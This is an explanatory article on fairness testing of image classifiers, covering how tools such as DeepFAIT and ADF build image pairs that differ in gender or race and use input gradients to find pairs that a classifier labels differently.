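# Gradient-based generation of discriminatory test images for fairness testing of image classifiers

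## What it means to test an image classifier for discrimination

Fairness testing is a branch of software testing that checks whether a program's output depends on a characteristic, such as gender, race or age, that should make no difference to the task. An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, and the usual test compares its labels for two versions of a picture that differ only in that characteristic. For example, a classifier that sorts photographs of faces into nine age groups might put a photograph of a man in the group for people in their thirties. An editing model then makes the face look like a woman's without changing the rest of the picture, and the classifier puts the new version in the group for people in their forties. If the edit changed only apparent gender, then that change caused the different label, which is a bug if the developer wants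 age estimates that do not depend on gender.

Gradient-based generation produces such cases in quantity. It starts from two versions of a photograph that receive the same label and adds the same small change to both, computed from the classifier's internals, until the labels differ. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Testing of Deep Image Classification with Adequacy Metrics*, built DeepFAIT, a testing framework for images, around this idea. They tried it on a face recognition network and on an age classifier like the one above, which they trained on the 108,501 face photographs in the FairFace dataset.

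### A definition built on pairs

DeepFAIT rests on a definition of individual fairness, the family of fairness definitions concerned with how a system treats one person compared with another, similar person. Write M for the classifier and let A and B be two values of a sensitive attribute, the characteristic on which the answer should not depend. Let T be a procedure that turns an image with attribute A into one with attribute B and preserves everything else. Then M is individually fair if there is no image x with attribute A such that

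M(x) ≠ M(x′), where x′ = T(x).

An image and its altered version form an image pair. The pair is discriminatory if the classifier gives the two images different labels, and fair if it gives them the same label. Many papers use "unfair sample" or "individual discriminatory instance" for a discriminatory pair.

This definition doesn't use the person's real age, so a pair counts as fair even if the classifier gets both images wrong by thirty years, provided both errors are the same. A single discriminatory pair is enough to show that M violates the definition, but M could still fail on the next photograph after passing on any number of pairs. The definition also includes T, so a verdict on M is only as reliable as the procedure that made x′.

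The underlying principle, that similar people should be treated similarly, comes from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011). The paper assumes a distance d(x, y) that measures how different two individuals are for the task at hand, and requires the classifier's output distributions for x and y to differ by no more than d(x, y). If the distance between two people who differ only in gender is zero, the classifier must produce the same output distribution for both. Dwork and colleagues considered justifying such a distance one of the hardest parts of their framework. Pair-based testing avoids most of this difficulty because it requires a judgement only about pairs of nearly identical people, but testers still have to produce those pairs.

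Group fairness instead compares rates across groups, such as the share of women and the share of men who get a loan. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) gives an example of discrimination that this comparison misses. A lender approves a random 30% of one racial group and the 30% of another with the most savings, so the approval rates are equal even though the lender applies different rules to the two groups. Other classifiers do well on pairs but have unequal rates across groups.

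### The oracle and the test suite

A test suite is the collection of inputs on which engineers run a program, usually after every change. Each test needs an oracle, a rule that decides whether the output counts as a failure. In an ordinary accuracy test of an age classifier, the oracle compares the output with the true age, which somebody has to know for each photograph. A discrimination test compares the outputs for a pair of photographs, so nobody needs to know the true age. As Galhotra and colleagues put it, "the equivalence of the output for the two inputs is itself the oracle". A program can therefore generate thousands of test cases and judge them without human labels.

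*Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), points out that the oracle problem is in one respect harder here than in ordinary testing, because the tester must look at inputs from different demographic groups together, and because different definitions of fairness call for different oracles. Someone also has to decide, before testing starts, which attributes are irrelevant to which task. A program that distinguishes cats from dogs ought to treat them differently, as Galhotra and colleagues noted, and a classifier that labels gender should change its answer when the gender in the picture changes.

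Galhotra and colleagues defined the causal discrimination score as the fraction of all possible inputs for which changing the sensitive attribute changes the output. The counterpart for photographs is the share of image pairs in which the two images get different labels. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, measured this share on edited face photographs that human annotators had checked. An ordinarily trained classifier for blond hair reached 95.53% accuracy but changed its label on 10.26% of the pairs. A smile classifier with 90.85% accuracy did so on 18.06%. Neither rate could have been guessed from the accuracy, though the sets were small, with 230 and 144 edited images, so the rates amount to roughly two dozen discriminatory pairs each.

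### Why a photograph is harder than a table row

Most early fairness testing used tabular data. In the Census Income dataset, a standard benchmark, each person is a row of 13 numbers, one of which is gender (0 for female, 1 for male). To make a pair of rows that differ only in gender, the tester copies a man's row and changes the 1 to a 0, which takes no skill.

A photograph has no column for gender that a tester can change. Apparent gender depends on the jawline, brow ridge, skin texture, hairline and facial hair, which are spread over thousands of pixels that also depend on age, lighting and identity. A tester can't collect the second picture either, since nobody can photograph the same person with different secondary sex characteristics. Another model, called an attribute transformer, has to generate it. DeepFAIT uses CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate images between two collections.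 *Gender Slopes* (2020) had already described a method that varied the gender and race of faces with an encoder-decoder network to test image classifiers that companies sell as a service.

What "everything else" means is also less clear in an image. Chen and colleagues distinguish causal fairness, where the tester changes only the sensitive attribute, as overwriting a column does, from counterfactual fairness, where the tester also changes whatever the attribute causes. The second is hard to avoid with faces, because a convincing edit from male to female has to remove any beard. Hair length goes along with gender in most photo collections, but Jung and colleagues class it as correlated with sex characteristics rather than caused by them, so on their definition it should stay the same. The editing instructions in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals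 from Real Photos* (2026) fix expression and approximate age but let hairstyle and accessories change where the new face would otherwise look incoherent. If the label changes between two such images, the hair may be the reason.

Test inputs are also easier to generate for tables, because a tester can fill in a row with random permitted values and get something that at least resembles a loan applicant. Random pixels look like static, so tests for image classifiers have to start from real photographs, or from a model that has learned what photographs look like, and make small changes from there.

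### Input gradients

A tester with white-box access, who can read the network's weights and internal computations, can choose those steps better than with the obvious method, random choice.

A neural network learns by reducing its loss, a single number J(θ, x, y) that is large when the network, with weights θ, gives little probability to the label y for the image x. During training, the backpropagation algorithm calculates how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Continuing the same calculation back to the image gives the input gradient, ∇ₓJ, which measures how much the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. This takes one extra pass through the network. A tester with only black-box access, who can submit images and see the network's outputs, cannot compute the input gradient directly.

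Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the input gradient into a one-line recipe for making a network fail, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here η is the change to add to the image. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, +1 or −1, and ε sets the size of the step. So every pixel with a nonzero gradient changes by the same small amount, in the direction that raises the loss.

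To a first approximation, the loss then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of all the gradients. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so many tiny contributions can add up to a large increase. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out, and the expected change in the loss is zero to the same approximation. Goodfellow and colleagues changed how GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, classified an image by using ε = 0.007, about the smallest brightness step that an 8-bit image can store. The original and altered images looked the same to the human eye.

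The method as it stands attacks one image to try to make the classifier mislabel it. Fairness testing needs two images that differ only in the sensitive attribute but receive different labels. The tester must therefore add the same perturbation to both images, so that they still differ only in that attribute.

### From random sampling to gradients

Themis, a 2017 tool by Galhotra and colleagues, takes a user-supplied list of input fields and their permitted values. It draws a row at random, tries the other values of the sensitive field, and records whether the output changes. If the output changes for a proportion p of r rows, the margin of error is z√(p(1 − p)/r), where z depends on the desired confidence. Sampling stops once the margin is small enough. Galhotra and colleagues ran Themis on 20 decision systems, 12 of them designed to avoid discrimination, and found cases where a supposedly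 corrected system discriminated against as much as 98% of a part of its input space.

Random sampling is a sound way to estimate how common discrimination is, but it finds few examples when they are rare or clustered in one part of the input space. *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) introduces Aequitas, a tool that searches in two phases. The global phase samples at random to find a few discriminatory inputs as starting points. If 1% of inputs are discriminatory, 500 draws will hit at least one with a probability above 99%. The local phase then changes the non-sensitive fields of each starting point by one unit up or down, and the more elaborate versions favour changes that have worked before. This relies on most classifiers being robust, meaning that they give similar inputs similar outputs, so the neighbours of a discriminatory input are probably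 discriminatory too. Up to 70% of the inputs that Aequitas generated were discriminatory.

*Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (Agarwal, Lohia et al., 2018) adapts symbolic execution, a technique from conventional program testing. Symbolic execution records the conditions a program checks on its way to an answer, negates one of them, and uses a constraint solver to find an input that takes the other branch. Because a neural network has no readable branches, the paper uses an explanation tool to fit a small decision tree to the model's behaviour around each input, then negates the tree's conditions. It reports 3.72 times more successful test cases than Themis, but on tabular data with logistic regression models, which are far simpler than any image classifier. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025)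 joins two copies of a network so that a solver can search directly for a discriminatory pair. If the solver exhausts every path, it can certify that no such pair exists under the chosen encoding, which sampling cannot do. This is impractical for most networks because they have too many paths and solving them takes too much computation.

Fairness testing began using gradients in 2020 with ADF (Adversarial Discrimination Finder), which steers its search with the input gradients of both members of a pair. In the extended version of the work, *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) reported finding about 25 times as many discriminatory samples on tabular data as the best earlier methods found in the same time. They plausibly attribute this to gradients being both specific to each input and quick to compute. Aequitas applies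 one learned set of preferences to every input, while the symbolic method tailors its search to each input but needs a slow solver. Gradients require white-box access to the classifier, and generators are still grouped by whether they need it. *FairLint-DL* (2026) places Aequitas and the symbolic method in a black-box family and ADF at the start of a white-box family.

ADF handled tables and, in the extended version, text. DeepFAIT, which shares its lead author, took the gradient search to photographs. A tester who follows it works in this order:

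1. Transform. Run each photograph through the attribute transformer to get an image pair.
2. Check. Give both images to the classifier. If the labels differ, the result is an original discriminatory pair, one that needed only a dataset photograph and the transformer. If they agree, the pair is fair and goes on to the next step.
3. Perturb. Add a shared perturbation, the same pixel change in both images, chosen with the help of their input gradients.
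4. Check again. If the labels now differ, the tester has a generated discriminatory pair. If not, perturb once more, up to a fixed number of rounds (ten in the DeepFAIT experiments).
5. Measure. Compare how the network's neurons respond to the two images of each pair, divide the range of that comparison into equal bins, and compute the share of bins that the test set reaches. This share is the fairness coverage.
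6. Add to the suite. Keep the discriminatory pairs, so that developers can run them against every later version of the classifier or put some of them into its training data.

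## Making the second image of the pair

If the attribute transformer T makes a man's face look like a woman's and also widens the smile, a smile classifier may correctly change its output, but the test will wrongly count the pair as discriminatory. Researchers have built T in several ways, which differ in the input they need and in which other parts of the image they tend to change.

### Translating between two collections of faces

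DeepFAIT transforms images with CycleGAN, a kind of generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator produces images while a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real photographs, and each improves in response to the other. CycleGAN translates between two collections of images, such as photographs of men and photographs of women, and doesn't need matching photographs of the same person.

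CycleGAN trains two generators and two discriminators together. T turns an image from A into one that should pass for a member of B, and a second generator, R, goes the other way. D_A and D_B are the discriminators for the two collections. Three losses control what the generators learn:

L_adv(T) = E[log D_B(x_B)] + E[log(1 − D_B(T(x_A)))]

L_id(T) = E[‖T(x_A) − x_A‖]

L_cyc = E[‖R(T(x_A)) − x_A‖] + E[‖T(R(x_B)) − x_B‖]

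Here x_A and x_B are photographs from the two collections, E is the average over them, and ‖·‖ is the overall size of a pixel difference. In the adversarial loss, L_adv, D_B gives the probability that an image is a real photograph from B. Training adjusts D_B to increase L_adv and T to decrease it, so T learns to produce images that D_B rates as real. The identity loss, L_id, measures how much T's output differs from its input. The cycle-consistency loss, L_cyc, measures how much an image changes after a round trip through both generators. Zhang and colleagues' printed formula for L_cyc omits the subtraction of the original image, evidently by mistake, since they explain that the two generators should recover the original.

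The total loss gives the identity terms a weight of 5 and the cycle term a weight of 10:

L = L_adv(T) + L_adv(R) + 5(L_id(T) + L_id(R)) + 10 L_cyc.

Zhang and colleagues trained the gender version of the transformer on CelebA, which has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, each photograph with 40 yes-or-no labels. They trained the race version on BUPT-Transferface, which other researchers had assembled for work on racial bias. They paired photographs of people of the same gender to train the race version, and photographs of people of the same race to train the gender version. Once trained, the transformer takes one photograph and produces one altered photograph. The photographs edited for the tests came from two other datasets, VGGFace and FairFace, so the transformer also had to work on pictures unlike those in its training data.

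None of the three losses refers to gender. The adversarial loss only pushes the output towards collection B, and B differs from A in more than gender. Many of the women in CelebA wear make-up, so adding make-up lowers this loss. The identity loss penalises every change, wanted or unwanted, and its weight partly determines how strong the edit is. The cycle loss should preserve the person, but it only requires that R can recover the original from the altered image. If T adds lipstick and R removes it, the cycle loss is no higher than if T had not changed the lips.

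Zhang and colleagues report no human check of the altered faces. Jung and colleagues, who later built their own pairs, judged that earlier GAN-based edits were too poor in quality, or changed too much else in the image, to measure this kind of fairness reliably.

### Flipping the network's own estimate of gender

*NeuronFair* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) did not use a generator. It tested face detectors, networks that detect whether a picture contains a face. These detectors have convolutional layers, which turn pixels into visual features, followed by a "head", a few layers that turn the features into an answer. Zheng and colleagues froze the convolutional layers, attached a second head to them, and trained it to predict gender or race. On two detectors, the new heads classified 92.8% to 94.4% of faces correctly.

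They then applied the fast gradient sign method to the new head, with the person's labelled gender or race as the label, to get a perturbation Δ, which adds a faint pattern to the original photograph x. If the head classifies x + Δ differently from x, the two images become a pair, and NeuronFair's search for discriminatory pairs can start from that pair. This method needs white-box access and a labelled attribute, but no image generator.

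However, Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to change a network's answer without visibly changing the picture. A faint pattern need not visibly alter the jawline or the beard, so someone looking at both images might well see the same man. x + Δ might therefore not have attribute B in the sense of DeepFAIT's definition, even though one classifier, with a known error rate of 6 or 7%, puts it in group B.

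It is also hard to tell what such a pair measures. The gender head and the detection head use the same convolutional layers, so a pattern that shifts the features enough to flip the gender prediction is likely to disturb face detection too. If the detector then misses the face, it may rely on gender-related features, or it may just be fragile, as most ordinary networks are under this kind of attack. A useful control would be a pattern of the same size that flips the prediction for an irrelevant attribute, such as whether the person wears a hat. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged a related problem, that a perturbation for one sensitive attribute may change another, but expected the effect to be slight.

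Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, considers it an advantage that adversarial changes are invisible. In Shukla's examples from a smile classification task, StyleGAN2, a widely used face generator, added heavy make-up and exaggerated the smile when making faces more feminine, and added wrinkles and harsher features when making them more masculine. Adversarial versions look like the original photograph, so a developer can train a classifier on them without teaching it those stereotypes.

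That is a good argument for using them as training data, but a weaker one for using them as test cases. A test for gender discrimination should show how the classifier treats people who appear to be of different genders, and two images of what looks like the same man can't show that directly. The faces in the StyleGAN2 pair do look different, but one also has a bigger smile, so a smile classifier that treats them differently may be responding correctly to the smile.

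### Editing a compressed description of the face

A third approach edits a short list of numbers from which a network can rebuild the face. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, trained a GAN on CelebA whose generator G turns a latent code z, a list of 128 random numbers, into a face of 128 by 128 pixels. They also trained an encoder, a network that estimates the code for a given image. For an attribute such as heavy make-up, they computed 800 codes from photographs with that label and 800 from photographs without it. They fitted a linear classifier to separate the two groups and took d, the direction at right angles to the boundary between them. Moving a code along d gives the edited image:

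x′ = G(z + λd), with λ between −1 and 1.

Positive values of λ gradually add make-up, and negative values gradually remove it. The starting faces in the experiments were random outputs of the generator, so both images in a pair were synthetic. One benefit is that any traces the generator leaves appear in both images.

The directions sometimes changed more than the intended attribute. Denton and colleagues balanced the groups for smiling and for CelebA's "Male" label before fitting the classifier, but moving along the make-up direction still sometimes added or removed a beard or changed the length of the hair, because these features go together in CelebA. They pointed out that when a smile classifier's score shifts after such an edit, the cause may be the make-up or another change. They proposed asking people which differences they notice between the two images. They inspected random samples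 themselves and found that the mouth generally stayed the same, but left a large study with human raters for later.

They also chose not to edit the "Male" attribute, and advised other researchers against editing gender in images. In their view, CelebA's label treats gender as binary and visible to any observer, celebrities show only a narrow range of gender expression, and an edit would alter several conventional signals of gender and call the result a change of gender. They recommend editing observable features such as beards or make-up instead. This also helps developers, because "the answer changes when we add a beard" is a more precise bug report than "the answer changes with gender". But even many separate tests of beards, make-up and hair are not equivalent to the test in DeepFAIT's definition, where gender is the attribute.

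*Gender Slopes*, by Joo and Kärkkäinen, edits gender and race directly. It uses a Fader Network, in which an encoder compresses the photograph x into a code E(x), and a decoder rebuilds the photograph from that code and a separate number, a, for the attribute. During training, a discriminator learns to predict a from E(x), while the encoder learns to prevent this. The decoder then has to get its information about gender from a, so changing a changes the apparent gender of the face.

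Joo and Kärkkäinen did not fully trust this separation, because the training photographs could contain biases. They therefore represented attributes such as smiling and age with separate numbers and held these fixed during the edit. They also located the facial skin in each photograph and kept only the changes there, leaving the hair and background unchanged.

They collected 64,500 photographs through image searches for 129 job titles, adding words such as "female" or "Hispanic" for variety, and synthesised more than 300,000 images from them. Each photograph got a series of seven images for gender or five for race, with the attribute value *a* running from −2 to 2. They ran these through image-labelling services from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai and fitted a straight line to how often each label appeared as *a* increased. The line's slope can show a gradual drift that a single before-and-after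 pair would miss. On these services, labels such as "nurse" and "scientist" tended to follow the real gender gap in the occupations, and race had less effect than gender.

Because the changes are restricted to facial skin, a strongly masculine face may end up under long, styled hair. This combination is uncommon in most photo collections, and a classifier may respond to how unusual the picture is. The more extreme versions also use values of a outside the training range of −1 to 1, although the paper describes the results as natural and plausible.

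### Written instructions and human filtering

Jung and colleagues used InstructPix2Pix, a 2023 diffusion model that edits a photograph according to a written instruction. Diffusion models produce an image by removing noise from it over many steps. They gave the model the instructions "turn the woman into a man" and "turn the man into a woman", and did not have to retrain it. They edited 720 test photographs from CelebA and 632 from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), another standard collection, with equal numbers of each sex and of each answer to the classification task.

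Five annotators then marked each pair as correct or incorrect, using written guidelines on which features should change and which should stay the same. A pair needed at least three "correct" votes to be kept. Only 230 of the 720 CelebA pairs (32%) and 144 of the 632 LFW pairs (23%) met this threshold, and they became the test sets CelebA-CF and LFW-CF.

In CelebA, the annotators rejected 57% of the edits that started from a woman and 80% of those that started from a man. Since the starting set was balanced, roughly two thirds of the pairs in CelebA-CF must have begun as photographs of women. Careful filtering can therefore improve the quality of the pairs but unbalance the test set.

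A second group of five annotators checked the surviving pairs. By majority vote, the sex had changed correctly in 96.5% of the CelebA pairs and 98.6% of the LFW pairs. Three other attributes, blond hair, grey hair and smiling, had stayed the same in an average of 96.0% of the CelebA pairs and 93.8% of the LFW pairs. Jung and colleagues chose these three because people can judge them fairly objectively. These averages are directly relevant to the two tasks, recognising blond hair and recognising smiles, but would be less reassuring for an age classifier because the check did not cover apparent age.

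Newer editors than InstructPix2Pix may fail less often, but its rejection rate of around 70% is a reason for caution in any test that uses edited images without filtering them. DeepFAIT does this with CycleGAN, an older kind of model. CycleGAN makes different edits and different mistakes, so the same rate can't be assumed to apply to it. But without a similar check, a tester can't tell how many of the discriminatory pairs come from bad edits.

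Checking is also fairly cheap. Jung and colleagues paid their annotators $360 in total, at $18 an hour. DeepFAIT's experiments use sets of up to 10,000 pairs. Producing that many would take about 36,000 edits at the same survival rate, and checking them would cost roughly $10,000 at the same cost per edit.

### Deciding what else should change

Annotators need to know which changes are allowed before they can reject an edit for changing too much. Jung and colleagues listed nine visible sex characteristics: facial hair, Adam's apple, skin texture, jawline, chin shape, brow ridge, cheekbones, lip fullness and hairline. They also allowed changes to make-up, which isn't a sex characteristic, because InstructPix2Pix tended to remove it when turning women into men and they didn't want to lose pairs for that reason alone. Some surviving pairs may therefore differ in make-up as well as sex, and a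 classifier that responds to lipstick could label the two images differently.

Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, make such decisions explicit. Their method, ImageCFGen, starts from a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes cause which others. One of their examples has an arrow from "young" to "grey hair", because ageing turns hair grey. The developer supplies the graph, and the method estimates from data how strongly each cause acts. To make an older version of a young person, it works in three steps:

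1. An encoder E takes the photograph x and its attribute labels a, and computes a code for everything in the picture that the labels don't cover.
2. The method sets "young" to "no" and recalculates every attribute that the graph places downstream of it. Grey hair may now appear, while attributes with no arrow from "young" keep their values. The result is a new list of attributes, a_c.
3. A generator G builds the new image from the old code and the new list: x_c = G(E(x, a), a_c).

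For a gender edit, make-up is a harder case than a beard, which nearly everyone would agree is caused by male sex characteristics. One tester may argue that social convention leads women to wear make-up, so gender causes it and the edit should change both. On that view, a classifier that scores people lower for wearing lipstick discriminates by gender. Another tester may argue that make-up is a choice that is only correlated with gender in these photographs, and would hold it fixed. Testers may disagree about hair length for the same reasons, though Jung and colleagues would hold it fixed.

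More photographs won't settle which causal model is right because, as Dash and colleagues note, two models can agree on everything one could observe, and even on the results of every experiment, and still imply different counterfactuals for the same person. The choice of model can have a large effect on the test result. In a separate experiment, Jung and colleagues edited only hair length in CelebA photographs, and an ordinary blond-hair classifier changed its label in 15.27% of cases, compared with 10.26% for the filtered sex edits. A transformer that also lengthens hair when it feminises a face could therefore produce many discriminatory pairs through the change in hair alone.

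Dash and colleagues didn't apply their method to gender. Like Denton and colleagues, they left out CelebA's "Male" attribute, arguing that inconsistent social perceptions of gender make it hard to draw an unbiased causal graph. They also describe ImageCFGen as an early prototype that is unsuitable for deployment, because it depends on an accurate graph and its generator may fail in unknown ways.

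Two of Dash and colleagues' ideas would improve a test even if the tester doesn't use the graph. The first is to compare the edited photograph with a reconstruction of the original, made by passing the original through the encoder and generator with its attributes unchanged. An encoder and generator never reproduce a photograph perfectly, so if the tester compared the edit with the original photograph, the classifier might react to slight blurring or other traces of processing. DeepFAIT lacks this protection because it compares a real photograph with a CycleGAN output. Its second generator, R, could provide a rough control, since R(T(x)) shows the original gender again after processing. If the classifier gives x and R(T(x)) different labels, the processing itself may be the cause.

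Their second idea is to record the direction of each label change. They tested a classifier trained on CelebA's labels to classify faces as attractive or not, and counted how often its predicted label changed under several edits, including two that should be harmless. Their bias score is the share of all images that switch to "attractive" minus the share that switch away from it.

| Edit | Labels that changed | Changes towards "attractive" | Bias score |
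|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 7.3% | 43.6% | −0.009 |
| Higher brightness | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |

Brightening the picture changed more labels than giving the person pale skin and different hair, so a simple count of changed labels would rank brightness as the bigger problem. However, brightening moved labels almost equally in both directions, which looks like general instability, while the edits with pale skin moved nearly all the changed labels in the same direction. DeepFAIT's oracle checks only whether the labels differ, so it treats both kinds of change alike. For age, a tester could easily record the direction too, by noting whether the edited face is classified into an older or a younger group.

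### When the label is a person's name

Even a perfect edit would leave a problem in one of DeepFAIT's two tasks, which is to identify the person in a photograph. Zhang and colleagues tested a network on VGGFace, which contains more than 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 celebrities. The network names the celebrity in each photograph with an accuracy of 97.28%. Under the pair-based definition, it is fair only if it still gives the same name after the photograph is edited to make the celebrity look like someone of another race or gender.

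This requirement is partly defensible. People often recognise an actor under heavy make-up, and some features that identify a person, such as the distance between the eyes, needn't change with apparent gender. But skin tone and face shape also help to tell 2,622 people apart, and a network that ignored everything related to race or gender would probably confuse more of them. The edited face also has no correct label, because no real person has that face. If a white actor edited to look Black now resembles a particular Black actor in the dataset, naming the second actor may be reasonable, but the oracle would count it as discrimination.

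Most of the edits seem to preserve identity. For another experiment, Zhang and colleagues made 40 slightly altered copies of the network, and these gave both images of a gender pair the same name in between 64% and 89% of cases. The requirement is therefore not unreasonable for this transformer, which may be making only mild edits. But in the remaining 11% to 36% of pairs, the label alone doesn't show whether the network was unfair or the edit removed what made the person recognisable. Zhang and colleagues list this among the limits of their study, saying that CycleGAN may end up "translating the attributes which implicitly encode unique identity" and may also alter the lighting. They consider changing a sensitive attribute while retaining as much other information as possible to be an open problem.

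This problem affects the FairFace task less, because a man edited to look like a woman of the same age should stay in the same age group, whoever the new face resembles. But the edit can still make the person look older or younger. StyleGAN2 added wrinkles when it made faces more masculine, and Zhang and colleagues describe matching their transformer's training images on race or gender but not on age. If someone looks close to the border between two age groups, a few added wrinkles could change the label. A tester could catch this by asking people to estimate the age of both faces, but no similar check would establish which name belongs to a celebrity whose apparent race has changed.

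## How gradients turn a fair pair into a discriminatory one

A fair pair can be very close to a discriminatory one. Suppose an age classifier puts a man's face, x, and a version edited to look like a woman's, x′, in the group for people in their thirties, but x′ is nearer the border with the next group. Darkening both pictures slightly might then move only x′ across the border. The tester has to find such a shared perturbation p, for which x + p and x′ + p get different labels.

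This kind of search comes from testing on tabular data, and *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) still describes it as the core of automatic fairness testing. DeepFAIT adapts its guidance from ADF, a method for tabular data that Zhang, Wang and colleagues introduced in *White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling* (2020).

### ADF on a table row

Like Aequitas, ADF has a global and a local phase. To cover different parts of the data, the global phase sorts the training rows into four clusters and takes starting rows, or seeds, from each cluster in turn. For a seed x with label y, it then works as follows:

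1. Check the row. Try every other value of the sensitive attribute. If any of them changes the label, record x and go on to the next seed.
2. Choose a counterpart. Among the rows that differ from x only in the sensitive attribute, take as x′ the one whose output for label y differs most from the output for x. A two-valued gender column leaves only one candidate, but age or race may offer several.
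3. Compute both loss gradients, g = ∇J(x, y) and g′ = ∇J(x′, y).
4. Compare their signs, feature by feature. Where the signs agree, move the feature one unit in that direction, which raises the loss for both rows. Where they disagree, leave the feature alone. Never move the sensitive attribute.
5. Clip. If a value has left its permitted range, replace it with the nearest permitted value.
6. Return to the first step with the new row, for at most ten rounds.

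Ten rounds are usually enough. In *MAFT*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a later method with the same outline and report that most searches that can succeed do so in fewer than five rounds.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate ADF with a man's row from Census Income whose predicted income level didn't depend on gender. One round changed five of the other 12 values, including weekly working hours, which rose from 40 to 41. The classifier then gave the man and his female counterpart different labels.

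Clipping caused the largest of the five changes. The row's country of origin had the code 100, which stands for a missing value. The same-sign rule lowered the code to 99, and clipping then lowered it to 39, the highest code for a real country. This replaced a missing value with a specific country. Even a one-unit change in this column is hard to interpret, because country codes have no natural order.

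Even so, the global phase finds many more discriminatory rows than earlier methods. From 1,000 Census Income seeds, it found 334 rows that showed gender discrimination, compared with 54 for the symbolic method and 37 for Aequitas.

Zhang and colleagues describe y as the row's true label. Raising the loss for the true label pushes a correctly classified row towards the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier's label changes. But if there are only two labels and the classifier misclassifies the row, the same step pushes the row further from the boundary. Zhang and colleagues' Census Income network was 88.15% accurate, so the step may move the row in the wrong direction for roughly one seed in eight. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using the classifier's predicted label.

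The local phase then makes up to 1,000 small variations on each discriminatory row. To keep the two labels different, ADF favours features with little influence on the output. It picks feature i with a probability proportional to 1/(|g_i| + |g′_i|) and moves it one unit up or down at random. In the example, working hours had a 61% chance of being picked, and lowering them from 41 back to 40 gave another discriminatory row.

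The local phase supplies most of the large totals in this literature. For gender in Census Income, the two phases together produced 47,644 distinct discriminatory rows, many of which must be near-copies. In *Dissecting Global Search*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how best to divide a fixed total of 100,000 local trials on tabular data. With ADF, 100 starting rows with 1,000 trials around each gave 17,694 discriminatory rows, while 500 starting rows with 200 trials around each gave 27,525. Using more starting rows therefore found more discriminatory rows than searching longer around each one, although the comparison left out the effort of finding the starting rows.

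### DeepFAIT's version for photographs

DeepFAIT applies ADF's same-sign rule to pixels. If sg and sg′ are the signs of the loss gradients for the two images, the perturbation at pixel value i is

p_i = (sg_i = sg′_i) · sg_i · step.

The bracket equals 1 if the signs agree and 0 if they don't. Zhang and colleagues used a step of 5 and at most ten rounds. They also generated pairs in two simpler ways that need no gradients:

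- **Random generation** multiplies the same step by −1, 0 or 1, chosen at random for each pixel value.
- **Gaussian-noise injection** draws each change from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 7. It imitates the grain that poor light or a hot sensor adds to a photograph.

Zhang and colleagues do not specify the pixel scale or whether each round adds to the previous one. A step of 5 makes sense only on something like the usual scale from 0 to 255, where it is about 2% of the range. If the rounds accumulate, as they do in ADF, a pixel value could move by up to 50 in ten rounds, almost a fifth of the range, which can be a visible change. If every round restarted from the original pair, no value could move by more than 5, but the gradient method would compute the same perturbation ten times, so accumulation is the more plausible reading.

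On that reading, the three methods differ in the size of their changes as well as in how they choose them. Gradient steps can continue in the same direction each round, while random steps partly cancel out. After ten rounds, a typical pixel value would have moved by about 13 under random generation, if −1, 0 and 1 are equally likely, and by about 22 under Gaussian noise. Also testing random perturbations of the same final size as the gradient-based ones would help show what the gradients contribute.

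### Widening the gap or approaching the boundary

Zhang and colleagues state the goal of all three methods as finding the p that maximises

M(x + p) − M(x′ + p),

the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two images. The direction in which this difference grows fastest is its gradient with respect to p, which is ∇M(x + p) − ∇M(x′ + p). A pixel is useful for this goal if changing it affects one output more than the other. The same-sign rule instead selects pixels that affect both outputs in the same direction, and so it pushes both images towards the decision boundary.

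An invented example with three pixels shows how much this matters. Suppose a classifier assigns label 1 if its score is positive and label 0 otherwise. The score is 2.0 for x and 0.8 for x′, so both images get label 1 and the pair is fair, with a gap of 1.2 between the scores. The score gradients are (0.6, −0.4, 0.3) for x and (0.5, −0.2, −0.1) for x′, and for simplicity they stay constant during the step.

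The loss for label 1 falls as the score rises, so the loss gradients have the opposite signs: (−, +, −) for x and (−, +, +) for x′. They agree on pixels 1 and 2. With a step of 1.2, the same-sign rule gives p = (−1.2, +1.2, 0), and the new scores are

x + p: 2.0 − 0.6 × 1.2 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.8

x′ + p: 0.8 − 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.2 × 1.2 = −0.04.

The labels now differ, so the rule that narrows the score gap has found a discriminatory pair, even though the gap has shrunk from 1.2 to 0.84. The rule that widens the gap follows the signs of the difference between the score gradients, (0.1, −0.2, 0.4), which gives the step p = (+1.2, −1.2, +1.2). This raises the scores to 3.56 and 1.52, a gap of 2.04, but both images still have label 1, so this rule finds no discriminatory pair here.

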